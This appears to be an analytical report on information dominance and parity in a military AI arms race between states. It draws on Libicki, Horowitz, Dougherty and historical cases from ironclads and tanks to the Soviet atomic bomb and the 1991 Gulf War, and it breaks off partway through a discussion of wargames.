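# Information dominance and information parity in an AI arms race between states

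## What information dominance and parity mean, and where AI enters

Information dominance, a term from American military thinking of the 1990s, means being so much better than an enemy at gathering, processing and using information that the advantage gives military dominance. Commanders have always wanted to know more than their enemies, and militaries have bought satellites, radar aircraft, computer networks and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) for this purpose. In GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*, Admiral Samuel Paparo says that AI lets US forces "see, understand, decide and act" faster than an enemy, and that this "decision superiority" will determine who wins. Chinese strategists also expect the force that best gathers and exploits information to gain a decisive advantage in future wars, according to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*.

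If both countries are right, each faces three questions. Is it risky to let the rival go first and then copy what works? How do rivals erode an information advantage? What would parity be, and how long would it last?

In this report, an information advantage is any lead over a rival in gathering, processing or using information, whether or not it decides the outcome. Older texts often call this "information superiority". Information parity means that neither side's information gives it a usable military or intelligence edge over the other. The two sides can know different things and still be at parity. Two navies are at parity if each can find all of the other's ships or if neither can find any, though the first situation would be much more tense.

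### Libicki's definition and his doubts

The definition of information dominance comes from *Information Dominance* (Libicki, 1997), a short paper that Martin Libicki wrote as a senior fellow at the National Defense University. He traced dominance to three sources. Command and control lets everyone on one's own side know where they and their comrades are, and act when they need to. Intelligence ranges from knowing roughly how the enemy has arranged its forces to locating a single vehicle precisely enough to destroy it with one shot. Information warfare confuses the enemy's sensors, communications, computers and commanders while protecting one's own.

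Libicki's account of how information becomes military power starts with precision weapons. Once an army can destroy nearly everything it can see, winning a conventional battle depends on detecting a target, identifying it, fixing its position and striking while it is still visible and vulnerable. Military writers call these steps, plus checking whether the strike worked, the kill chain. The 1991 Gulf War made American officers confident that they could complete this chain faster than anyone else. Around 2000, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". War on the Rocks pointed out in 2019 that this had not happened despite two decades of progress in computing.

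Libicki was doubtful from the start, mainly about the word "dominance". An air force can keep another air force on the ground, but with a few exceptions, such as jamming, one side's use of information does not stop the other side from using it too. An American satellite watching a Chinese port does not prevent a Chinese satellite from watching Guam. An information advantage is therefore the difference between how much information each side has, and both amounts can rise.

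He also observed that the two sides seldom need the same information. A modern force needs a great deal just to function, while a simpler one can manage on less. In Somalia in the 1990s, American troops could see objects from far away, but their adversaries understood the campaign and the country's politics better. Sensors could not close that gap. They could spot a pick-up truck but could hardly tell whether it had a machine gun or harmless machinery in the back. His remaining objection was that good tactical information seldom rescues a bad strategy. Following the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, he held that the most valuable knowledge in war is knowledge of oneself, of what one wants and how badly, and after that an understanding of the enemy.

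Information warfare is the only one of Libicki's three sources that takes information away from the enemy, and he thought it was extremely difficult. Outsiders rarely know which links in an enemy's network matter. Cheap, widely spread networks route around damage, encryption protects messages, and an attacker often cannot tell whether an attack has worked. He concluded that success depends largely on the other side's mistakes.

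### Where AI acts in the decision cycle

The decision cycle is the time from observing something to acting on it. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, did much to shape the idea. He described conflict as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that whoever ran the loop better and faster would win. AI can shorten the decision cycle at several points.

AI can sort what the sensors collect. In 2023, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery and maps was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*. No staff of human analysts can look at all of that, but software can pick out a vehicle that was not there yesterday and ignore the rest.

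It can also fuse sources, so that a radar track, an intercepted call and a photograph of the same truck appear as one object on a screen. This kind of fusion began before the current generation of AI. In Iraq in 2007, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, began combining its intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from patrols. Processing the data inside Iraq cut the time it took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. The main American system for fusing sources is now the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. A Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

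A newer use of AI is to propose courses of action. The Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

The savings in time and labour look large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It also suggests that AI could shorten the 72-hour timetable on which American staffs have planned air sorties for decades. These figures come from the American side and don't measure how often the targets were correct. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports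 that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised the concern that people may be unable to check targets as fast as the software works.

An unrepaired software flaw may let an intelligence service read a rival's messages or switch off its radar, unless the defender finds and repairs it first. AI that finds flaws quickly makes both attacker and defender less dependent on luck, which bears on Libicki's doubts about information warfare. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, adds a possibility that requires no break-in. AI might infer protected facts, such as what ministers probably decided in a closed meeting, from unprotected ones. The paper leaves open whether AI will shorten the time for which states can keep secrets. If it does, it could do so for all states at once.

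### A worked illustration: two sides that both get faster

The following example uses invented figures to show a consequence of Libicki's point that both sides can improve together.

Suppose a mobile missile launcher moves at random times, on average once an hour, and a strike fails if the launcher has moved since it was spotted. If the attacker's decision cycle lasts T minutes, the chance that the launcher stays put for that long is exp(−T/60). One side has a cycle of 20 minutes and the other a cycle of 180. Suppose both sides then adopt AI and halve their cycles, then halve them again.

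| Faster side's cycle | Slower side's cycle | Faster side's chance of a hit | Slower side's chance of a hit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 180 min | 72% | 5% | about 14 |
| 10 min | 90 min | 85% | 22% | about 4 |
| 5 min | 45 min | 92% | 47% | about 2 |
| 10 min | 10 min | 85% | 85% | 1 |

The faster side is nine times as fast in each of the first three rows, but its advantage shrinks. This is because the ratio of the two chances depends on the difference between the cycles in minutes, which falls from 160 to 80 to 40. The slower side gains more from the added speed. The first halving gives the faster side 13 more hits per hundred attempts, but it also raises that side's losses from 5 per hundred to 22.

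How much this matters depends on how the lead is measured. In percentage points, it falls only slightly at first, from 67 to 62. A commander with plenty of missiles and few launchers to lose might be content with the second row, but one whose plan relied on being almost untouchable would not be.

The last row shows parity at ten minutes each, which is still risky. Each side can hit what it sees 85% of the time, so whichever shoots first may destroy most of the forces that could have shot back. Pruet and colleagues list this kind of speed as a threat to stability because fast decisions can feed a spiral of escalation.

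The arithmetic leaves out the target's response. If the launcher's crew starts moving every ten minutes instead of every hour, the 20-minute attacker's chance drops from 72% to 14%. The crew needs more fuel for that, but no AI. Decoys also work, by sending a fast kill chain to the wrong place. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 RAND study on the MIT Security Studies Program's site, treats hiding versus finding as one of the basic contests that AI will affect. It is not obvious that the finders will gain more. The War on the Rocks essay suggested that deception might turn out to be AI's best military use.

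### Models, fielded systems and knowledge

When officials say that one country is ahead in AI, or that another has caught up with it, they may mean the AI models each state can obtain, the systems its forces have fielded, or what its commanders know during a conflict. Two states can be equal in one of these while one is far ahead in another.

Models spread fastest, because commercial firms build them and much of the underlying technology is public. For that reason, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes the contest as one over how quickly they are adopted, integrated and fielded. In mid-2026, published estimates put the best openly available Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls that lead close to meaningless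 for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. The argument holds up well for planning air raids or moving ammunition, but it is too strong if a new model can do something valuable within weeks of its release, as one that finds software flaws can.

The obstacles to fielding AI are mostly mundane. CSET studied ammunition resupply and air planning and found that getting the data was harder than writing the software, because the data sat with individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit used. Computing power is another limit. A senior official explained in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the Pentagon cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. Even so, Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran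 began. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that has the technology but cannot assimilate it to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Two states with the same model may therefore field very different forces, and a state with a slightly worse model may field a better force than its rival.

Equal systems do not bring equal knowledge either. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) explains that data about real combat is scarce, that enemies deliberately feed false data to sensors, and that systems tend to fail when a war differs from their training data. Some uncertainty would remain with any software, especially about what the enemy will do next. The United States later tried out early versions of Maven in Somalia, Libicki's example from the 1990s. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring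 group Airwars, found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm to civilians there. Civilian harm is a rough measure of what a commander knows, because it also depends on how many strikes he orders and what risks he accepts. But a force that could reliably tell armed trucks from harmless ones should have reduced that harm.

### Analytic superiority

Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, draw a policy conclusion from this in *From Data to Victory* (2026). They call the race to deploy AI "the wrong race" and argue that militaries should seek analytic superiority, meaning the advantage that comes from collecting and processing data, building models and using them in military systems, "while degrading or denying an adversary's ability to do the same". The quoted condition matters most here, because if one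 side's use of information does not stop the other's, a state that wants a lasting lead has to interfere with its rival, for instance by corrupting the data on which the rival's models depend. Everything Libicki said about the difficulty of such interference applies here, and a rival can attempt it too.

They also argue that a good-enough model in service always beats a better one in the laboratory. Their example is British air defence in the Second World War, which used radar to detect bombers and a simple geometric rule, the "Tizzy angle", to set the fighters' course. When controllers knew the bombers' altitude, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90% and saved several minutes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reaches a similar view from an administrative perspective: how broadly a military integrates a capability matters more in competition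 than being first to field the most advanced system.

Grossman and Goldman's argument is weakest where the model itself is the weapon. They note that small, specialised models found some of the software flaws that Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had found in spring 2026. Their source is a company's blog post. There may also be flaws that only the larger model could find, and an attacker may need only one of them.

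They close with a thought experiment and leave it unanswered. Blue uses the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to advise commanders and run supply lines for a distant war. Red puts small models on mobile phones, links nearby phones and aims to overwhelm Blue's analysis in the first 24 hours. A ranking of the two sides' best models would put Blue ahead but would be little help in predicting who would win.

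Many arguments for racing also assume that a head start lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a temporary lead in speed need not become a permanent strategic position, and that without permanence the case for giving up safety to gain time fails. Grossman and Goldman give a business example of a lead that did last. Google unveiled a new way of storing and searching enormous quantities of data in 2003 and later added a faster method of processing it. By the time competitors had an open-source equivalent, Google had moved on to the next generation of its own technology.

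## Ironclads, tanks and the atomic bomb: how earlier leaders and followers fared

In the nineteenth century Britain had the world's largest navy. It deliberately let other countries try out new kinds of warship first, then built more of them. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011), a history of naval competition between 1840 and 1890, calls this the government's golden rule: "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate".

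Germany also came second with tanks, as did the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, but neither chose to. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks after the First World War, and the Soviet Union was building its bomb as fast as it could. Only the case of ironclads, wooden or iron warships with iron armour, tests waiting as a deliberate policy. The other two cases are more useful for showing how followers catch up and why leaders fail to profit from being first.

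### Gloire and Warrior

France laid down the Gloire at Toulon in March 1858, according to Sondhaus's *Ironclad Revolution*. The ship had iron armour, a steam engine and guns that fired explosive shells. Navies had used all of these for years, but nobody had combined them in a large seagoing warship. France could not match Britain's number of wooden ships, so it hoped to make that advantage matter less. The designer, Dupuy de Lôme, promised that one such ship among wooden ones would be like a lion among sheep.

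The British knew about the Gloire well before its launch. A British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, saw the ship under construction in the yard and watched French gunners fire at iron plates from twenty metres. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, at first made light of Claremont's report, but then changed his mind. He explained that he had waited because a country with so large a navy had no interest in introducing a costly new class of ship until a foreign power forced it to, when doing so became "a matter not only of expediency, but of absolute necessity".

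France launched the Gloire in November 1859. Britain launched its reply, the Warrior, thirteen months later. It was nearly twice the size, more heavily armed and built entirely of iron, whereas the Gloire had a wooden hull under its plates. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* gives these numbers of ironclads in commission:

| Year | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 1 | 2 |
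| 1862 | 5 | 4 |
| 1863 | 5 | 5 |
| 1864 | 5 | 11 |
| 1867 | 15 | 24 |
| 1870 | 16 | 34 |

France had one more ironclad than Britain in 1862, but two years later Britain had twice as many as France. The main reason was Britain's greater industrial capacity. Britain made more than four times as much pig iron as France in 1858, and by StrategyPage's count it laid down 49 ironclads between 1858 and 1870, compared with France's 23. Naval Gazing's *HMS Warrior* also attributes the Gloire's wooden hull to France's industrial limits. Breemer doubts this, since an iron hull would have needed about 2,000 tons of metal and France produced 872,000 tons of pig iron in 1858. He thinks Dupuy de Lôme wanted to try different construction methods. If Breemer is right, France had enough iron for any particular ship but could not keep building at the British rate.

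How long a follower takes to catch up depends heavily on that rate. Suppose the leader builds *a* ships a year, and the follower starts *h* years later and builds *b* a year. The leader is *ah* ships ahead when the follower starts, and the follower draws level *ah*/(*b* − *a*) years later. A follower that builds twice as fast catches up in a time equal to the original head start. One that builds 20% faster needs five times as long, and one that builds at the same rate never catches up. Britain built about twice as fast and started a little over a year late, though the figures fit only loosely because both countries ordered ships in batches.

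Waiting also saved Britain from building too many early ironclads. The Gloire and the Warrior had 4½ inches of armour. By 1865 new warships needed six or seven inches to resist the latest guns, and by 1870 nine. Breemer quotes the historian James Phinney Baxter, who pointed out that the stronger navy has another reason to hold back, because a radical innovation may turn its own fleet "into junk" and give everyone a fresh start.

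The delay's main effect on Britain was public fear of a French invasion. One proposal was to spend £4.15 million on turning London into a fortified camp. That would have bought eleven ships like the Warrior, which cost about £377,000 according to Hampshire Prints' *HMS Warrior (1860)* (2026). The fear was exaggerated. France had one ironclad in commission in 1861, and in 1860 it had 49 wooden steam battleships to Britain's 58. Dupuy de Lôme's ironclad might have won a battle, but it could hardly have held the Channel long enough to land an army.

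The policy worked less well with guns. After a series of accidents, the British navy went back from breech-loading to muzzle-loading guns in 1865. By the mid-1870s French and German breech-loaders clearly had better range and penetration. Britain launched its first ship with breech-loaders on open, armoured mountings ten years after France did. The delay did no great harm, but this was partly luck. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, the French government cut its naval budget by a quarter and its fleet from 439 ships to 137.

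Some French officers concluded that France should stop competing in ironclads. For the price of one, it could buy as many as fourteen torpedo boats. France also built an experimental submarine, the Gymnote, which twice slipped through a blockading fleet in exercises in 1890. The French navy soon returned to big ships, but the officers' idea was sound. Of the 34 battleships and battlecruisers that all sides lost in the First World War, gunfire from other big ships sank only four. Britain could build more ironclads than any rival, but that was little protection against a weapon that made ironclads a poor investment.

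### Tanks and aircraft carriers

Britain first sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916. Germany built very few during that war, and its soldiers suffered for the lack of them in 1917 and 1918. But in May and June 1940, Germany defeated France and drove the British army off the continent in six weeks.

The Germans won because they had a better idea of how to use their machines together. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) notes that both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could have supported troops on the ground. The Germans concentrated their tanks in armoured divisions with motorised infantry and artillery, directed them by radio and used aircraft to clear the way, while the French had spread many of their tanks among the infantry.

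A single campaign is weak evidence for the power of organisation. The French command also sent its best mobile forces into Belgium while the main German attack came through the Ardennes, and a different French plan might have changed the result. But the campaign is good evidence against the value of being first, because Britain's 24-year head start with the tank gave it almost no advantage in 1940.

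The aircraft carrier supports the same conclusion more firmly, because two countries independently overtook the inventor. Britain built the first carrier in 1918. Its navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank two of Britain's most powerful ships off Malaya.

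Once a navy had learned to use carriers in this way, its lead lasted a long time. A carrier's purpose was obvious, but launching and recovering aircraft at sea and coordinating them with the rest of a fleet takes years of practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. As of 2018, Horowitz judged that China was only starting to become competent after two decades of work. Rivals may find it easier to copy a visible invention than the routines of the people who operate it.

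### The American atomic monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Few Americans had expected the monopoly to end so soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). He knew how much industry the project had required and did not believe the Soviet Union could supply it. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement, as War on the Rocks recounts.

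Scientists disagreed widely about when the Soviets would have a bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an estimate of five years from 1946, which was only two years off. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that it wouldn't surprise him if they had no bomb before 1970. The Air Force was the only institution to get the date right.

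The Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as the agency learned more. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest that was "remotely possible", according to a memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

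Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the mistake largely to a misjudgement of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the world's rich ores, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The analysts therefore assumed that it could run no more than a small reactor. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, told them that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire American output was three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the calcium must be for a programme that was going badly. The Soviets were actually mining poor but usable ore in the Urals.

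Espionage helped the Soviets a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other agents had given them details of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet device may have been very similar to it, according to the website Lynceans. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the spying had been of no benefit. Even with the stolen designs, the Soviets still had to find ore, build reactors and separate the plutonium. The CIA had learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously worried about slow progress in the summer of 1947, well after the main thefts. The Soviets also had help from German scientists, an official American history of the project published in 1945, and, as Steury stresses, the certainty that a bomb would work. The Americans had lacked that certainty, and secrecy after Hiroshima could not have kept it from the Soviets.

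The United States might not have known when its nuclear monopoly ended. Its interim network for detecting foreign nuclear tests had begun routine operation only that spring, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents.

The atomic monopoly brought the United States less political influence than many officials had hoped. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans answered the blockade with an airlift. They had few bombs, perhaps 50 in mid-1948, and a threat to destroy Soviet cities over access to Berlin was hard to believe. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in reply. The bomb may still have deterred Stalin from doing something worse.

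Because the Soviet Union was second to build an atomic bomb, it spent four years unable to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The American government did not carry out such strikes. Soviet safety in those years therefore depended partly on American restraint and partly on the shortage of American bombs.

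### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers an explanation for why Britain benefited from the ironclad but not from the aircraft carrier. His adoption-capacity theory holds that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and "organisational capital", his term for the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

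Expensive innovations that leave the organisation mostly intact favour rich, established powers. Ironclads were one example, since the British navy could keep thinking in terms of big ships and big guns. Innovations that upset careers and doctrine can put the richest states at a disadvantage, because their forces have the most to unlearn. If an innovation requires both money and upheaval, few states will manage it, and those that do may keep their lead for decades, as happened with carriers. The atomic bomb was enormously expensive but required little change in an air force that already had bombers, so a determined state with a large economy could follow.

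Organisational capital is harder to measure than money. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected to Horowitz's use of a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, and suggested using its size instead. Horowitz himself warns of a related risk of circular reasoning, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. The theory is therefore better at explaining in hindsight which navy mastered the carrier than it would have been at predicting this in 1918.

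In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He thought the length of a first mover's lead would depend on where the useful technology came from. If commercial firms develop it, as with software that recognises objects in images, they spread it themselves, competitors in other countries copy it, and a military lead is hard to keep. The advantage then goes to whoever organises best around tools that everyone has, as in 1940. If the important systems have no civilian counterpart, the first mover may keep its lead for much longer. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates an entire battle, which might depend on secret data and have to work while an enemy tries to deceive it.

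Training an AI system can take a great deal of expensive hardware, but running it takes far less. If only a few countries can afford the training, others will have to buy trained systems or steal them.

Horowitz kept to this view in a later interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. He said that first movers gain most from technology that is expensive, complicated and purely military, such as stealth aircraft, which gave the United States an enormous advantage. He expects competition in AI to be "a marathon rather than a sprint", in which a country that falls behind can catch up. He acknowledged that others think the first country to build AI with general human-level abilities might be able to lock out everyone else.

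Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed every army but gave none of them a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better comparison and argue that sole possession of AI far beyond human ability could leave rivals at the owner's mercy. The historical cases can't settle this, since even the atomic bomb did not leave rivals at the mercy of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other state had one.

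### When it is safe to follow

A state can follow most safely when the leader cannot use its head start decisively. That depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up, and the size of the technical gap is a poor guide to this. France's Gloire was far better than any ship Britain had afloat, but France had only one. A few hundred atomic bombs in 1946, with the aircraft to deliver them, would have given the United States a much more decisive advantage than the handful it had. The follower must also consider how the leader will behave as its advantage runs out, as Russell's proposal shows, because it made sense only if the monopoly was going to end.

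A follower benefits from being able to build faster once it starts. With weapons that fight their own kind, such as ironclads, it needs to outproduce the leader. A nuclear follower can manage with less, because even a few bombs that would survive an attack may be enough to deter the leader from attacking. When the innovation is mainly a new way of fighting, the follower needs to train and reorganise faster, and a large industrial base may not help much.

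Finally, the follower must be able to get the knowledge. Claremont got it by visiting a dockyard and Fuchs by working in the laboratory. Soviet scientists learned the most basic fact, that a bomb was possible, from the news. Skills learned only through practice are much harder to obtain, and so are technologies like stealth that no civilian firm has a reason to develop.

A state that is strong in one of these respects can tolerate some weakness in another. The Soviet Union was very vulnerable for four years, but it had good spies and could put huge resources into a single project. These strengths and weaknesses are hard to judge in advance. Walker could wait with some confidence because his government could count the hulls on French slipways. The CIA could not observe Soviet reactors in the same way, and it misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. Horowitz expects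 progress in AI to be hard to measure from outside, and thinks governments will therefore tend to assume the worst about their rivals.

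## The Gulf War and the American claim to information dominance

In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had occupied the previous August. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, modern tanks and aircraft, and engineers who had spent months building defences, but it lost in six weeks. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), a report to Congress, estimated that Iraq lost about 3,800 tanks and the United States lost 15 in combat. The coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties and lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft. Many American defence thinkers came to see superior information as a main reason for the result.

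### The unnoticed flanking move

Coalition aircraft controlled the sky almost from the first day, so Iraq could not fly reconnaissance missions over Saudi Arabia. The opening strikes also hit Iraqi headquarters and communications. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The New Waves of War* (1997) reports that planners had picked 78 such targets, and that Iraqi units had lost contact with their superiors 28 minutes after the war began. The claim about lost contact is probably too strong, since Iraq organised an attack on the Saudi town of Khafji twelve days later.

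While Iraqi commanders could not see behind the front, the coalition moved a large armoured force westward through the desert. US Marines threatened a landing on the coast to keep Iraqi attention there. When the ground attack began in late February, the armoured force drove more than 250 miles in 100 hours and enveloped the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops.

When the coalition secretly moved an army west in 1991, it could check whether the Iraqis had noticed, which commanders usually cannot do. It had two prototypes of Joint STARS, a converted airliner with a radar that picks out moving vehicles at long range, by night and in most weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSTARS Wars* (2009) credits them with confirming that the Iraqis did not react to the move. The aircraft also spotted an Iraqi corps retreating from Kuwait, and air strikes based on their data destroyed 58 of the 61 vehicles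 in one convoy.

Joint STARS, a radar aircraft, nearly missed the war. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, cancelled his request for it because engineers were still testing it, then changed his mind in December. Tagg (2015) recounts in *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm* that the aircraft reached Saudi Arabia on 12 January and flew their first mission two days later, with crews who had still been training on the flight over. "Quite frankly, we had no idea what we were looking at," said Colonel Martin Kleiner, who had formed the army's part of the unit. The crews learned quickly, and at Khafji the radar showed that no reinforcements were following the Iraqi attack. The coalition's commanders could therefore treat the attack as a local battle and leave their main plan unchanged.

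Satellite navigation helped the ground forces cross the desert, and thermal sights often let them find and hit Iraqi vehicles before the crews could fire back. Because the Global Positioning System was still new, the Pentagon had to rush extra receivers to the troops, and it wanted more after the war.

The coalition still lacked some important information. The Department of Defense admitted that the morale and intentions of Iraqi forces and leaders had been unclear, that field commanders had wanted more reconnaissance pictures, and that mobile missile launchers had been hard to find. Libicki's complaint that sensors reveal little about what an enemy wants applied even to this one-sided war.

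### What the precision weapons achieved

The U.S. Air Force (1991) reported that the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs, made up 2.5% of the attacking aircraft on the first day of the war and hit over 31% of the targets. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), spent more than three years matching strike records to damage reports and interviewed over 100 pilots. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) concluded that many claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about the F-117 and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

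Guided weapons made up only 8% of the tonnage but 84% of the munitions bill, so a ton of them cost about 60 times as much as a ton of unguided munitions. On average, aircraft dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed, although supporters of guided weapons had spoken of "one target, one bomb".

A good part of the waste came from poor information. Pilots flew high to stay safe, and from there they often could not tell a tank from a truck or see whether a target was already destroyed. Clouds, smoke and even humidity degraded their sensors. Damage reports came late, so pilots bombed some targets again unnecessarily. The coalition was much better at starting the kill chain than at its last step, checking the result.

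### Joint Vision 2010 and Joint Vision 2020

The war's lessons became doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1996 plan for how American forces would fight in 2010. The chiefs wanted "more than just an edge" over the enemy in information. They defined information superiority as the ability to "collect, process, and disseminate an uninterrupted flow of information" while exploiting or denying the enemy's ability to do the same.

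The chiefs expected this superiority to change how armies concentrate their strength. A commander who is unsure where the enemy is, or whose weapons often miss, has to gather many troops and guns in one place, which takes time and gives the enemy a large target. With accurate weapons and the enemy's exact location, small units spread far apart could hit the same targets at once and would be harder to find. The chiefs predicted that the new technologies together would make forces more lethal by "an order of magnitude" (about ten times).

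They applied the idea to manoeuvre, strikes, troop protection and supply. Success in all four would bring "full spectrum dominance", meaning that American forces would dominate every kind of operation, from disaster relief to the most intense war.

The phrase became the central term of *Joint Vision 2020*, which General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed in 2000. It now meant the ability to "defeat any adversary and control any situation", alone or with allies.

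The claims in both documents were more careful than their slogans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1996 that technology could not eliminate the fog of war and that the pursuit of information superiority would invite "resourceful enemy attacks on our information systems". By 2000 they were calling such superiority "transitory". Rivals could buy commercial satellite services and digital communications cheaply, so the United States would not necessarily keep a wide technological lead in every area. Its advantage would have to come from people, training and organisation. The armed services had therefore been warned of what might go wrong, but most of the wars they planned for and fought in the next two decades gave them little reason to act on the warning.

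### A product of circumstances

The Pentagon was the first to list reasons why 1991 might be a poor guide to later wars. It noted that the coalition had months to bring in its forces and that Iraq had almost no allies. The Soviet threat had faded, so an American corps could leave Germany. Iraqi troops sat in fixed positions in open desert, with few civilians around. Nobody interfered with American satellites. Tagg adds that Joint STARS worked less well in the mountains of Bosnia a few years later.

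In 1996 GAO objected that the armed services were planning to fight the same war again. The coalition had chosen when the war began, where it took place and when it ended, and plans for new aircraft and munitions assumed a similar advantage. The services were spending over $58 billion on 33 types of guided weapon. The Air Force expected that in a future war with Iraq it would assign nearly 43% of targets only to guided weapons in 2002, up from 19% in 1995. The Pentagon answered that better weapons would correct the faults of 1991. Some of these weapons used satellite guidance, which works through cloud, but their use gave a capable enemy another reason to jam satellite signals.

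Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, called the information dominance of the Gulf War a "fleeting phenomenon" in *Confronting Chaos* (2021). He said it came from American investment, "a perfect opponent, and luck". During the Cold War, he explained, American engineers had designed information systems to survive Soviet attack. After 1991 they designed these systems for wars with countries like Iraq and North Korea, which could not threaten satellites, computer networks or radio links. The United States added many more such systems during the wars after 2001, while China and Russia built weapons to attack them. By 2018, the wargames behind the new strategy were showing that information systems had become the biggest American vulnerability in a war with either country.

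Luck and a weak opponent only partly explain the coalition's victory. Iraq had a large and sophisticated air defence system, and Saddam Hussein had said no air force had ever decided a war. The coalition's aircraft beat that system because the United States had spent decades and a great deal of money preparing to fight a stronger enemy. Dougherty's argument is most convincing about the period after the war, when the Pentagon stopped preparing for strong enemies but kept adding systems that only a strong enemy could break.

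### Dougherty's case for fighting with degraded information

In an October 2020 wargame, an American team tested the Pentagon's new concept for a war with a major power. General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it "failed miserably." The concept assumed that American forces could have the kind of information dominance they had in 1991.

In *More than Half the Battle*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Dougherty (2021) argued that no new system would restore that dominance against China or Russia. He and his colleagues ran more than ten wargames set around 2030, mostly over Taiwan and the Baltic states, and then tested some of the results with thousands of runs of a computer model.

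One of his reasons is that both rivals now have accurate long-range weapons and the sensors to aim them. When information systems worked in the games, both sides suffered catastrophic losses. In more than eight games set in the Indo-Pacific, typical losses of ships and aircraft exceeded the combined American and Japanese losses in the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway. When the systems failed, both sides struggled to work out what was happening.

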